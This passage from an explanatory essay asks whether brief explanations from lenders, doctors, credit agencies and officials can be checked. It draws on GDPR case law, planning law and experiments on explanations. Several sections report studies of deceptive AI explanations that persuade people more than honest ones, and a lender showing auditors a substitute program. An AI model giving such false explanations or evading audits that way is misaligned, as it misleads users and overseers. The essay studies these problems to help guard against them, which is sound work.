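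Nguyen cites research suggesting that this happens. After a magazine began ranking American law schools, administrators at first weighed the rankings against other goals, but within a decade most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal. But much of his evidence concerns published scores like these. A patient who asks her doctor for his reasons isn't ranking him against other doctors, so she may put much less pressure on him to change how he decides.

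The main reply to Nguyen is that secrecy protects mistakes and self-interest as well as skill, and he largely accepts this. He discusses Jeremy Bentham's view that the public should always watch officials with suspicion because power corrupts them. Nguyen says outsiders find it hard to tell whether an expert is corrupt or is pursuing something valuable that other people can't yet see. He thinks scrutiny is most justified when the experts are likely to be biased or corrupt and the people watching them are careful and well-intentioned.

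The pressure he describes can also improve decisions. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, explain that the law requires people to give reasons partly because this makes them decide more slowly and carefully, and pushes them towards decisions they can defend. A loan officer who dislikes untidy people should feel limited by having to give reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanations of AI decisions have the same effect, since a machine doesn't worry about its reputation or what colleagues will think. They fear that such explanations will mainly strengthen the authority of whoever uses the system.

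Nguyen's argument also gives little support to the doctors who hid cancer diagnoses. He says that patients are the experts on their own values, so a doctor can't tell from his medical skill how a patient would want to spend her last year. Similarly, he argues that people who build machine-learning systems have no special expertise in fairness. A lender therefore can't claim that only its engineers can understand why postcodes should count.

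The paediatrician's case is harder. She could honestly say, "He looks grey and limp to me, and I've learned to take that seriously." The parents can understand this even though they couldn't have made the judgment themselves. If her hospital refuses to accept experience as a reason, it encourages her to invent a better-sounding one. But if a bank always accepts that kind of reason, the loan officer can turn down the untidy man and say that she had a bad feeling about him.

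### Testing an omission

Version B of the refusal letter left out the postcode that led the lender to refuse the loan. Several tests might help us decide whether the lender was concealing something.

One test is whether the listener would decide differently if she knew what was left out. Knowing about the postcode might not change the applicant's plans for improving her record, since clearing her missed payments would get her the loan anyway. But she might complain, or apply to a lender that ignores postcodes. So the omission is material if we count decisions about whether to accept or contest the refusal.

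By this test, Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician was wrong to stay silent about a risk because her patients would probably request a caesarean if they knew of it. That was a reason to tell them. But the test can require too much disclosure. Some patients would reject a good surgeon because of his religion, and he has no duty to tell them what it is. The courts' standard of a *reasonable* patient helps with this, though people will disagree about what is reasonable.

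We could also ask whether the explainer would be willing to let the listener know that something was left out. Ruth's doctor could easily say, "There's more to this, involving antibodies, if you'd like to hear it," but the lender would be much less willing to write, "We have left out a factor that led us to refuse your loan."

A bank may have a good reason not to reveal how it detects fraud, but it can say that it is keeping its methods secret. The doctors in Oken's survey told a researcher that they preferred to hide diagnoses, but the test is whether they would have told the patient that they were hiding something.

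People may also apply this test too leniently to themselves. In an experiment by Rogers and colleagues, people who misled others with true statements thought they had been fairly honest, but those they misled strongly disagreed. A lender that asks itself whether applicants would mind the omission may make the same mistake. It would do better to show some applicants both the letter and the full list of factors, and ask whether they mind what was left out.

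Finally, we can ask who gains from the omission. Leaving out the postcode made a complaint less likely without making the lender's letter shorter or easier to read. This is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't prove concealment. A busy doctor saves time by giving a short explanation, even when it is a perfectly good one. Someone can also conceal something without any obvious benefit, as Montgomery's obstetrician may have done.

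The first test shows that the postcode was a material omission, but we also need to know why the lender left it out. If its staff didn't know that postcodes mattered, they gave a bad explanation without concealing anything. If they knew, and mentioned the credit history because fewer people would object to it, they misled the applicant with true statements. She would find it hard to tell which had happened.

 

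Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that telling people what would have changed a decision can leave them dependent on the experts and officials who explain it. The applicant can act on what the lender tells her about her missed payments, but she depends on the lender to choose which change to mention.

Suppose a loan applicant phones the lender and asks whether her address counted against her. A clerk who knows that it did and says "No" is lying. If he instead says "We look closely at how people have repaid their debts", he is answering a direct question by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. If he doesn't know, he can say so and offer to find out. The lender can easily check by running her application again without the postcode penalty. If it refuses because it would rather not know the answer, it can no longer call the omission an honest mistake.

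## Can people tell a true account from a persuasive one?

The applicant who phones the lender about her address has to decide whether to believe the answer. She can't see the lender's system, so she can judge it only by the clerk's words and her impression of him. If a plain account of the reasons is usually enough, people in her position must be able to judge such accounts reasonably well. Experiments suggest that people often notice when a reason is poor or doesn't support the conclusion, but are much worse at noticing when it is false or leaves something out.

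### An empty reason at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that people will accept any reason at all comes from an experiment in a university library in New York, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people just before they put their money in a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some of them no reason and told others, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which sounds like a reason but gives the listener no new information, since people use photocopiers to make copies.

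The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. These are the numbers who agreed:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a big one. They concluded that people respond to small requests out of habit, and start paying attention to the reason when agreeing would take some effort.

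Later writers often forgot about the big favours. The marketing professor Jonah Berger credited the results to the power of the word "because", and Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation. A post on a statistics blog, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), points out that across small and big favours combined, 50 per cent of people agreed after the empty reason and 62.5 per cent after the real one.

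The result for small favours is also shaky, because it depends on five people (14 agreed instead of 9). The difference is 33 percentage points, with a standard error (how much it could vary by chance) of 14 points, so it is only just statistically significant. The evidence that the empty reason worked better for small favours than for big ones is weaker still.

Attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, found that people at photocopiers agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when they claimed to feel really sick. Both have the form of a reason, so people must have been listening to the content. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original results. But Folkes had changed the wording, and Langer and colleagues replied that they had only claimed people are *sometimes*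 mindless. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the original pattern but argued that agreeing to a request is a poor measure of mindlessness.

That objection seems right. Someone who lets a stranger copy five pages may think the reason is silly and still want to be polite, so the experiment shows little about what people believe. If Langer and colleagues were right about big favours, a patient considering surgery should pay close attention to her doctor's reasons, because she has much more to lose. But paying attention may not help her if the doctor gives a false reason that would be a good one if it were true.

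### Good reasons that are false

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied experts in law and criminal justice, who might be expected to judge explanations carefully. The researchers built a program that used race and gender, among other things, to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They showed the experts either the program's real rules or an explanation that omitted race and gender but included factors such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Experts who saw the explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program than those who saw the real rules.

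This ratio means that at most about one in ten experts trusted the program after seeing its real rules. The ratio alone isn't enough to work out how many the explanation fooled. If one in ten trusted the program then, the explanation convinced 98 per cent, but if only one in fifty did, it convinced fewer than 20 per cent.

The experts' trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, which is a sensible thing to check in a bail decision, but they could check only the factors it showed. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match a program's output in every case and still mislead people. This can happen when other facts about a person are correlated with the ones the explanation omits, as postcode can be with ethnicity.

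Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, ran a larger experiment with the general public, asking 1,192 Americans to rate how true 20 statements were. Each participant saw either news headlines or trivia. After each rating, an AI system told them that the statement was true or false, and they could change their rating. Some participants got only this verdict, while others also got an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

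The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines and doubt about true ones more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. Being good at resisting the first answer that came to mind did not reliably protect people, and neither did trusting AI less.

One possible reason is that a dishonest explainer can offer vivid details that an honest one lacks. For example, one false headline claimed that an organisation had announced an event. The honest explanation was that the organisation hadn't said anything about such an event, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour and named one of the stops.

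However, the paper mislabels one of its trivia examples. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If participants saw this item, or others like it, some "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded them because they were correct. A mistake in the trivia wouldn't affect the results for headlines, which different participants rated. Danry and colleagues also chose the best of several explanations for each statement, so typical GPT-3 explanations might have persuaded fewer people.

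Participants did notice bad logic. They found a deceptive explanation less credible when it wouldn't have supported the verdict even if true. Suppose someone tells you that a bridge must have closed because it is a hundred years old. You can tell that the reason is weak without knowing the bridge's age, because plenty of old bridges are open. This kind of check would not have helped the untidy man whose loan officer blamed his irregular income, because an irregular income is a reason to refuse a loan.

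### Reading too much into a true explanation

People can also form false beliefs from entirely true explanations. Eiband and colleagues studied whether people trust software that gives "placebic" explanations, the software equivalent of "because I have to make copies". *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) instead used accurate, informative explanations.

In one study, 200 people in the UK learned about a system that predicts someone's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Each explanation contained enough information to judge one statement but not the other.

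For example, a bar chart showed how much each measurement mattered to the system overall. For this kind of explanation, 68 per cent of participants correctly judged the statement that could be checked against the chart. But many also thought they could tell whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, which the chart did not show.

Participants were best at recognising what an explanation left out when it described a change that would have led to a different prediction. Even then, only 39 per cent realised that they couldn't tell how important the measurements in it were, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three answers. A lender that tells an applicant "Without the missed payments, we would have accepted you" should therefore expect her to conclude that those payments counted most against her, whether or not they did.

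Listeners are only partly to blame for this. People normally expect a speaker to mention what matters most, so "cannot infer" is a strict standard. But the participants were also overconfident. With the bar charts, and with explanations that showed the whole model, people who wrongly thought they could judge the second statement were more confident than those who realised they couldn't.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations that are easiest to understand are also the easiest to misinterpret. Their evidence is mixed, because participants had the most trouble understanding the whole model but read too much into it about as often as into the bar chart.

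Such mistakes could have serious consequences. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a judge who learns that the most important factors in a prediction about a defendant were his unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record. She throws out his plea agreement because of these factors, even though the system predicted that he was *unlikely* to commit another crime.

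### One letter, many possible rules

Even a careful reader can't tell from a single letter which rule a lender used. Suppose Nadia earns £30,000 a year and has missed three payments. A lender refuses her a loan and writes, "You missed three payments. If you had missed none, we would have accepted you." She could get this letter under any of these rules:

| The lender's rule | Nadia | Nadia with no missed payments | Is the letter true? |
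|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone who has missed three payments | Refused | Accepted | Yes |
| Refuse anyone who has missed three payments and earns under £40,000 | Refused | Accepted | Yes, but it leaves out her income |
| Refuse everyone in her postcode | Refused | Refused | No |

Nadia knows only that the lender refused her, and it would have done so under any of the three rules. To find out whether the letter is true, she would need to know what the lender would have decided if she had not missed payments.

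Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that lies about its AI system's reasons to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and lies about why. They prove that if the company runs the system on its own computers and customers see only the system's answers, a customer can't tell from a single explanation whether the company is lying.

Nadia can learn more by talking to her neighbour Tom. He also earns £30,000, but he has never missed a payment. The lender refused him too, and wrote, "Your income is too low. We would have accepted you if you earned £35,000." The lender has told both of them that it considers only income and missed payments.

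Each letter is believable by itself, but they can't both be true of the same rule. If Nadia's letter is true, the lender accepts people who earn £30,000 and have missed no payments. Tom fits that description, but his letter is true only if the lender refuses people like him.

The neighbours can't tell from the contradiction which letter is false, or whether both are. They also can't tell that the lender was using their postcode. They might begin to suspect this if they met someone from another part of town who had the same income and payment record as Tom but got a loan.

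In practice, the lender could explain the contradiction by saying that another factor distinguished Nadia from Tom, or that it changed its rules between the two letters. If people made the decisions, one of them may have been honestly mistaken about her own reasons. Two applicants this similar would also be hard to find. If a lender considered a hundred factors with only two possible values each, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, possible applicants. Le Merrer and Trédan found that someone who compares several explanations is unlikely to catch a lie in practical settings.

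Two explanations can also differ without contradicting each other. Martens and colleagues point out that a single decision can have several correct explanations, and that running the same method twice on the same decision can produce different lists of important factors. In one of their examples, a bank tells an applicant that she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan request. It deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she were a man. Both statements are true, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a contradiction. She would learn more by comparing her application with that of a man with the same finances who got the loan.

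Sometimes even comparing every applicant wouldn't reveal a false reason. If everyone in Nadia's postcode had a short credit history and nobody elsewhere did, the lender would refuse the same people whether it used postcodes or credit histories. It could then give all of them the same false reason without contradicting itself. Someone would have to test the system on invented applicants to find out which one it used.

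### Relying on trust instead

People who can't judge an explanation may have to rely on whoever gives it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that this can happen even when both sides are honest, share some knowledge, and are willing to make an effort.

They imagine a doctor who wants an engineer to explain how a "random forest" works, a program that combines the answers of many simple decision trees. The engineer could start from the doctor's experience of seeking second opinions, but he may not think of this during a short consultation. If he starts with mathematics instead, the two may run out of time, even though they had enough common ground for a good explanation.

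In their model, the explainer knows N concepts, and the listener already knows K of them. The explainer tries one concept after another until she finds one they share, and then builds the explanation from there. The average number of tries is

N / (K + 1)

An explainer who knows 300 concepts will need 100 tries on average if she and her listener share two of them, 30 if they share nine, and 10 if they share 29. Each additional shared concept helps a little less than the one before, so Truong and colleagues' formula has no threshold, although they describe a "critical mass" of shared knowledge beyond which explaining becomes much easier.

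The explainer and the listener don't know how much knowledge they share, and each failed explanation suggests that they share less than they hoped. If they initially consider every amount of shared knowledge equally likely, the first attempt has a one in two chance of success. That chance falls to about one in three after one failure and about one in four after two.

If a successful explanation is worth 30 minutes of their time and each attempt takes 8 minutes, the first attempt is worth 15 minutes to them, the second 10, and the third 7.5. The third is worth less than the time it takes, so they should give up after two failures. They may still share many concepts, but they can't know this.

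The model probably makes explaining look harder than it is. Its explainer searches without knowing which concepts the listener is likely to know, whereas an experienced doctor has learned which comparisons work with patients and can also just ask them. The model is also about teaching a new concept, and Ruth's doctor didn't have to teach her how antibodies work before telling her why he advised surgery.

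Truong and colleagues regard trust as a poor substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a claim on trust can't easily adapt it to new situations or explain it to others. They also warn about "facile explanations" from language models, which sound convincing but are spurious. People who come to trust a model because of such explanations may ask it for fewer explanations later, though the paper doesn't test this. Danry and colleagues' results make it more plausible that such explanations would persuade people, but their participants rated only 20 statements each, so the experiment can't show whether people gradually stop asking for explanations.

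Truong and colleagues would prefer people to trust an AI system because of its record, as they trust a calculator that has always been right, but Nadia's lender has no such record with her.

### What it means to be convinced

How much a convincing explanation should change someone's mind depends on how often false explanations are also convincing. Suppose a hypothetical patient finds 80 per cent of true explanations convincing, and 60 per cent of false ones. If she initially thinks an explanation is as likely to be true as false, finding it convincing raises the chance that it is true only from 50 to 57 per cent, since 80 / (80 + 60) is about 0.57.

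Most patients start with more confidence in their doctors than that. If 95 per cent of doctors' explanations are true, then with the same numbers, 96 per cent of the convincing ones are. The patient has good reason to believe her doctor, but almost entirely because doctors' explanations are usually true. Finding this one convincing adds very little. Danry and colleagues found in their experiment that false explanations convinced people more often than true ones. Where that happens, feeling convinced is a slight reason to doubt the explanation.

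She can learn more when an explanation fails to convince her. In the same example, she is unconvinced by 20 per cent of true explanations and 40 per cent of false ones. If she first gave an explanation a 50 per cent chance of being true, finding it unconvincing should lower her estimate to 33 per cent.

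## How can a short account be checked?

A patient's best reason to believe her doctor is that doctors' explanations are usually true. This is partly because other people can check evidence that the patient can't. Another surgeon can examine Ruth's scan, and a court can order the hospital to hand over her notes. Her doctor knows this when he explains why he advises surgery, so the possibility of a check protects her even if nobody carries one out.

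Many institutions give the person affected a short account and let someone with more time, training or legal power see the long one. For example, shareholders read a summary of a company's finances, while an auditor can inspect the ledgers. But this arrangement fails if the people who can see the long account don't check it properly, as an Austrian woman found when she wanted a mobile phone contract.

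### A refused phone contract

A phone company refused to give a woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses people's credit by computer, had rated her a poor risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it didn't have to tell her anything more.

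It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explains very little. Suppose a company gives people up to 10 points each for age, address and sex, then takes the average. Someone with 9, 8 and 7 points scores 8, and someone with 1, 2 and 3 points scores 2. The company could truthfully tell both of them that it had weighted the three factors equally.

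In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The company should have explained its logic, or at least given adequate reasons why it couldn't. It told CK nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information. She went to court again, and this time the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

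- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind her score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different people got the same value.

The ranges can matter a great deal. If everyone aged 18 to 25 gets two points for age and everyone older gets eight, turning 26 could alone change whether someone gets a phone.

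The company was also supposed to give CK a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check all this. If someone with identical data had a different score, she would know that the company's account contained an error.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information CK received, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment used to make the decision had found her not creditworthy enough for a bill of 10 euros a month. The court worried that if people couldn't verify what companies told them, companies could give false information and the right to an explanation would be worthless.

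### What the company has to explain

The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet can't meet this demand just by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

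The company instead has to describe what it did so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. It has to do this even if its calculations are complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

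This has the same weakness as the lender's claim about missed payments, since the company chooses which change to mention.

The Court also addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and the phone company's refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it prepared for the phone company, CK could demand a copy. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal, since an accurate account of another calculation would not be enough, and why that result differed from the one it had given her.

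But the Court did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The Advocate General, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union before they rule, had argued in a 2024 opinion that the information should be complete enough for her to check that the company's stated method led to its result. The Court did point out that she has a separate right to see her personal data, which would help her notice a wrong date of birth. If the company lied about its method, the word "actually" would make the lie unlawful, but it wouldn't help her discover it.

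Someone other than the customer may be able to check a short account. When a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when trade secrets were at risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

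An official might therefore see the formula and the list of other people's scores even if CK never does. The commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still can't get the weights directly. The Advocate General, however, had thought that a proper explanation should include the criteria and their weights, and that this would rarely threaten trade secrets because the company could keep the algorithm itself private.

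### Brief reasons for a planning decision

English law has a longer history of requiring officials to give reasons, and judges have also resisted demands for long ones. In one case, Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on land she owned in the Green Belt, where the rules forbid most development. The local council refused her planning permission, but a government inspector allowed her to stay. He explained in a few paragraphs that she was seriously ill, that moving would disrupt her treatment, and that she had nowhere else to go. He also gave some weight to her being a Gypsy.

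An earlier inspector had refused her permission in 1998, so the obvious question was why she should get it now. The new inspector answered that the council's Gypsy sites, which had some room in 1998, were now full, and that her health had become much worse.

The Court of Appeal overturned the inspector's decision, partly because it wanted "a much fuller analysis" before anyone set aside Green Belt policy. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, restored the decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Lord Brown wrote that reasons must be intelligible and adequate but can be brief. They must show how the official resolved the main points in dispute, but they need not cover every relevant consideration. He added that not everyone would have reached the same decision, "but there is no mystery as to ..."

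Someone who challenges an official's reasons as inadequate must also show that the inadequacy has seriously harmed her interests. For example, a developer might be unable to tell from a refusal whether a different plan would succeed, or an objector might have real doubts about whether the decision was lawful.

The inspector had not discussed Mrs Porter's illegal occupation of the land. The Court of Appeal thought this alone was enough to overturn the decision. Lord Brown disagreed, because she hadn't based her case on how long she had lived there. If she had argued that moving would break friendships she had made over the years, the illegality would have weakened her argument and mattered much more. Whether an omission is material can therefore depend on the arguments made in the case.

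This standard is difficult to apply to a loan refusal, partly because Lord Brown relied on the fact that decision letters go to people who already know the issues and arguments. The council had taken part in a public inquiry and could read the medical reports, so it had seen much of the long account before it received the short one. A rejected loan applicant has usually seen only her own application.

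The standard is also better at exposing unclear reasons than false ones. Judges don't readily assume that a sensible explanation hides a mistake. If the inspector had secretly owed Mrs Porter a favour, his letter would have read just as well. Only outside evidence would have exposed him, just as the US Supreme Court needed outside evidence to find the reason for the census question contrived.

### Credit refusals in the United States

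US lenders must give people they refuse the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The letter in version B would be hard to defend because it listed the short credit history but left out the postcode, which lowered the applicant's score more.

This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in 2026, but lenders still have to give their reasons. The amendments, listed in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. They cover special lending programmes, the discouragement of applicants, and "disparate impact", which is when a policy that looks neutral does disproportionate harm to a protected group.

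An honest letter may now be less useful, though. Suppose an applicant learns that her postcode counted against her, and most people in that postcode are black. She could previously cite Regulation B to argue that using postcodes was discriminatory even if nobody intended it. The CFPB has since removed the provisions that supported such claims, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Applicants may still try to bring these claims under the Act itself, which lets them sue lenders for damages, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

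The change may also mean fewer inspections. The NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the new rule, claims in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending. If so, lenders will have less reason to fear that anyone will compare their letters with their records.

### When a person makes the final decision

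CK had a right to an explanation because the decision about her was automated. The phone company refused her, but the Court of Justice had held in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A bank might avoid this rule by having an employee consider the score along with other things.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers more of these cases. It applies when a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's part in it. If a clerk approves whatever the system outputs, an honest explanation would have to include that fact. According to the trade association Leaseurope, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

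It is less clear whether people can use this right yet. In July 2026, legislators amended the European Union's *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not Article 86, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk, and that they will apply to credit systems only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that Article 86 is in force but that no credit system yet falls under it.

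### Asking for more

Under all these rules, much depends on what people can do if they doubt the account they get. The simplest option is to ask for more information, which works well when an explanation is vague or rests on the wrong data, such as another customer's missed payments.

Asking can also expose a contradiction. CK could see something was wrong because the company told her she had good credit. A dishonest company has to keep each extra answer consistent with its others.

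But the same company is still answering the questions, so if it lied in the letter, it can lie again on the phone, perhaps more carefully. Asking also takes persistence. CK's phone contract was worth 120 euros a year, and most people would have switched companies rather than pursue the case. CK waited more than five years between winning in the Austrian federal court and getting the Court of Justice's ruling.

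### Sending in an inspector

An inspector can protect people who never complain. Suppose a lender sends out thousands of refusal letters and 2 per cent of them give false reasons. If an inspector picks 100 letters at random and can recognise every false one, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

So checking 100 letters gives the inspector an 87 per cent chance of catching the lender, however many thousands it sent. If he recognises only half the false letters he reads, the chance falls to about 63 per cent. The calculation doesn't apply if the lender chooses which letters he checks.

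Inspectors can see information that customers can't. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work. Their staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so a company can't easily argue that an inspection would expose its formula to competitors. But the company must have kept the information. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues observe that requiring reasons helps preserve records for later reviews.

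The City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing CK's rights, but it accepted an explanation that a court had already found inadequate. The later court did better because it recognised that it needed an expert. An inspector can also fail by being too close to the company, or by having too little time to do more than check that a letter contains reasons.

An investigator can also test people's decisions. To test the loan officer who refused the untidy man, he could send her pairs of applicants with the same finances, one in a suit and one unshaven, and see whom she refused. This would reveal her bias even though she sincerely believes her stated reasons.

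### Looking at the record

A track record can reveal patterns that no single letter shows. If the lender published its decisions without names, researchers might notice that people in Nadia's postcode get fewer loans than people elsewhere with similar incomes and payment records. The list of scores in CK's case would have served a similar purpose, and the Advocate General suggested that anonymous examples of other people's assessments might help her understand her own.

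A 2023 US rule required many lenders to report why they had turned down small businesses, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* explains. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the 2026 version drops that requirement. This reduces lenders' paperwork but makes it harder to see whether a lender gives different reasons to similar businesses.

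Small records can mislead. Suppose Ruth's surgeon has removed 50 thyroids without leaving anyone permanently hoarse. A surgeon whose true risk is 1 per cent per operation has a 61 per cent chance of such a record (0.99^50), but one whose risk is 4 per cent still has a 13 per cent chance. The clean record is encouraging, but 50 operations are too few to rule out the higher risk.

An excellent record doesn't show that someone's reasons are honest. A surgeon who recommends operations for the fee may still operate very well. His patients recover, and nobody can tell from the published figures that some of them would have been better off with tablets.

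### Punishing false reasons

Penalties make people take the other checks seriously, though they don't uncover anything themselves. Suppose a lender saves an average of 50 euros in complaint costs each time it gives a false reason instead of mentioning someone's postcode. If regulators catch one false letter in a thousand, a lender that cares only about money will keep lying unless the fine for each letter caught is more than 50,000 euros. If they caught one in ten, a fine of more than 500 euros would be enough. Better inspection can therefore deter lying as effectively as much larger fines.

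It makes sense to punish lies to inspectors especially heavily, because everyone else relies on what inspectors find. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, companies that give misleading information to the authorities under the AI Act risk fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent of their annual turnover. They might also owe money to a customer they misled. The GDPR, for instance, gives people a right to compensation.

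Fines would have little effect on the loan officer who doesn't know that untidiness influences her, because she doesn't know her account is false. Harsh penalties could also make honest officials write defensively. Lord Bridge, in an earlier planning case that Lord Brown quoted, warned against turning the duty to give reasons into a test of officials' drafting skill rather than their reasoning. A bank that feared a fine for every imperfect sentence might replace its plain letters with pages written by lawyers.

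### When the inspector can't follow the system either

The expert in CK's case asked for a formula and a value for each factor. That works for a system that adds up points, but in a neural network CK's address might have no fixed value. An inspector also wouldn't understand the network's millions of weights any better than CK would.

Someone who can rerun a lender's system can check what the lender told a borrower about her missed payments, but it is much harder to confirm that nothing else mattered. If the system uses a hundred factors, changing each one separately takes 100 tests, changing every pair takes 4,950, and changing every group of three takes 161,700. A computer can manage that, but there are about 17 trillion groups of ten, and each factor may have many possible values. If the system penalises an unusual combination of ten facts, the tester could search for a long time without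 finding it. The tester can therefore check many of the specific claims in the lender's letter exactly, but has only limited evidence that the letter omits nothing important.

He also has to make sure he is testing the right system, because a lender could give him a program that passes his tests and use a different one for its customers. He can run last month's applications through the program and compare the results with the decisions customers received. Differences would show that something was wrong, but a perfect match wouldn't prove that the two programs treat every new applicant alike. If the lender changes its system every week and deletes the old versions, he can't make the comparison.

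The Court of Justice held that complicated calculations don't relieve a company of its duty to explain, and it made no exception for companies that don't understand their own systems. A lender that can't say why it refused Nadia therefore can't defend itself by arguing that nobody could. It has to test the system enough to give her a true answer, or stop using it to make decisions.
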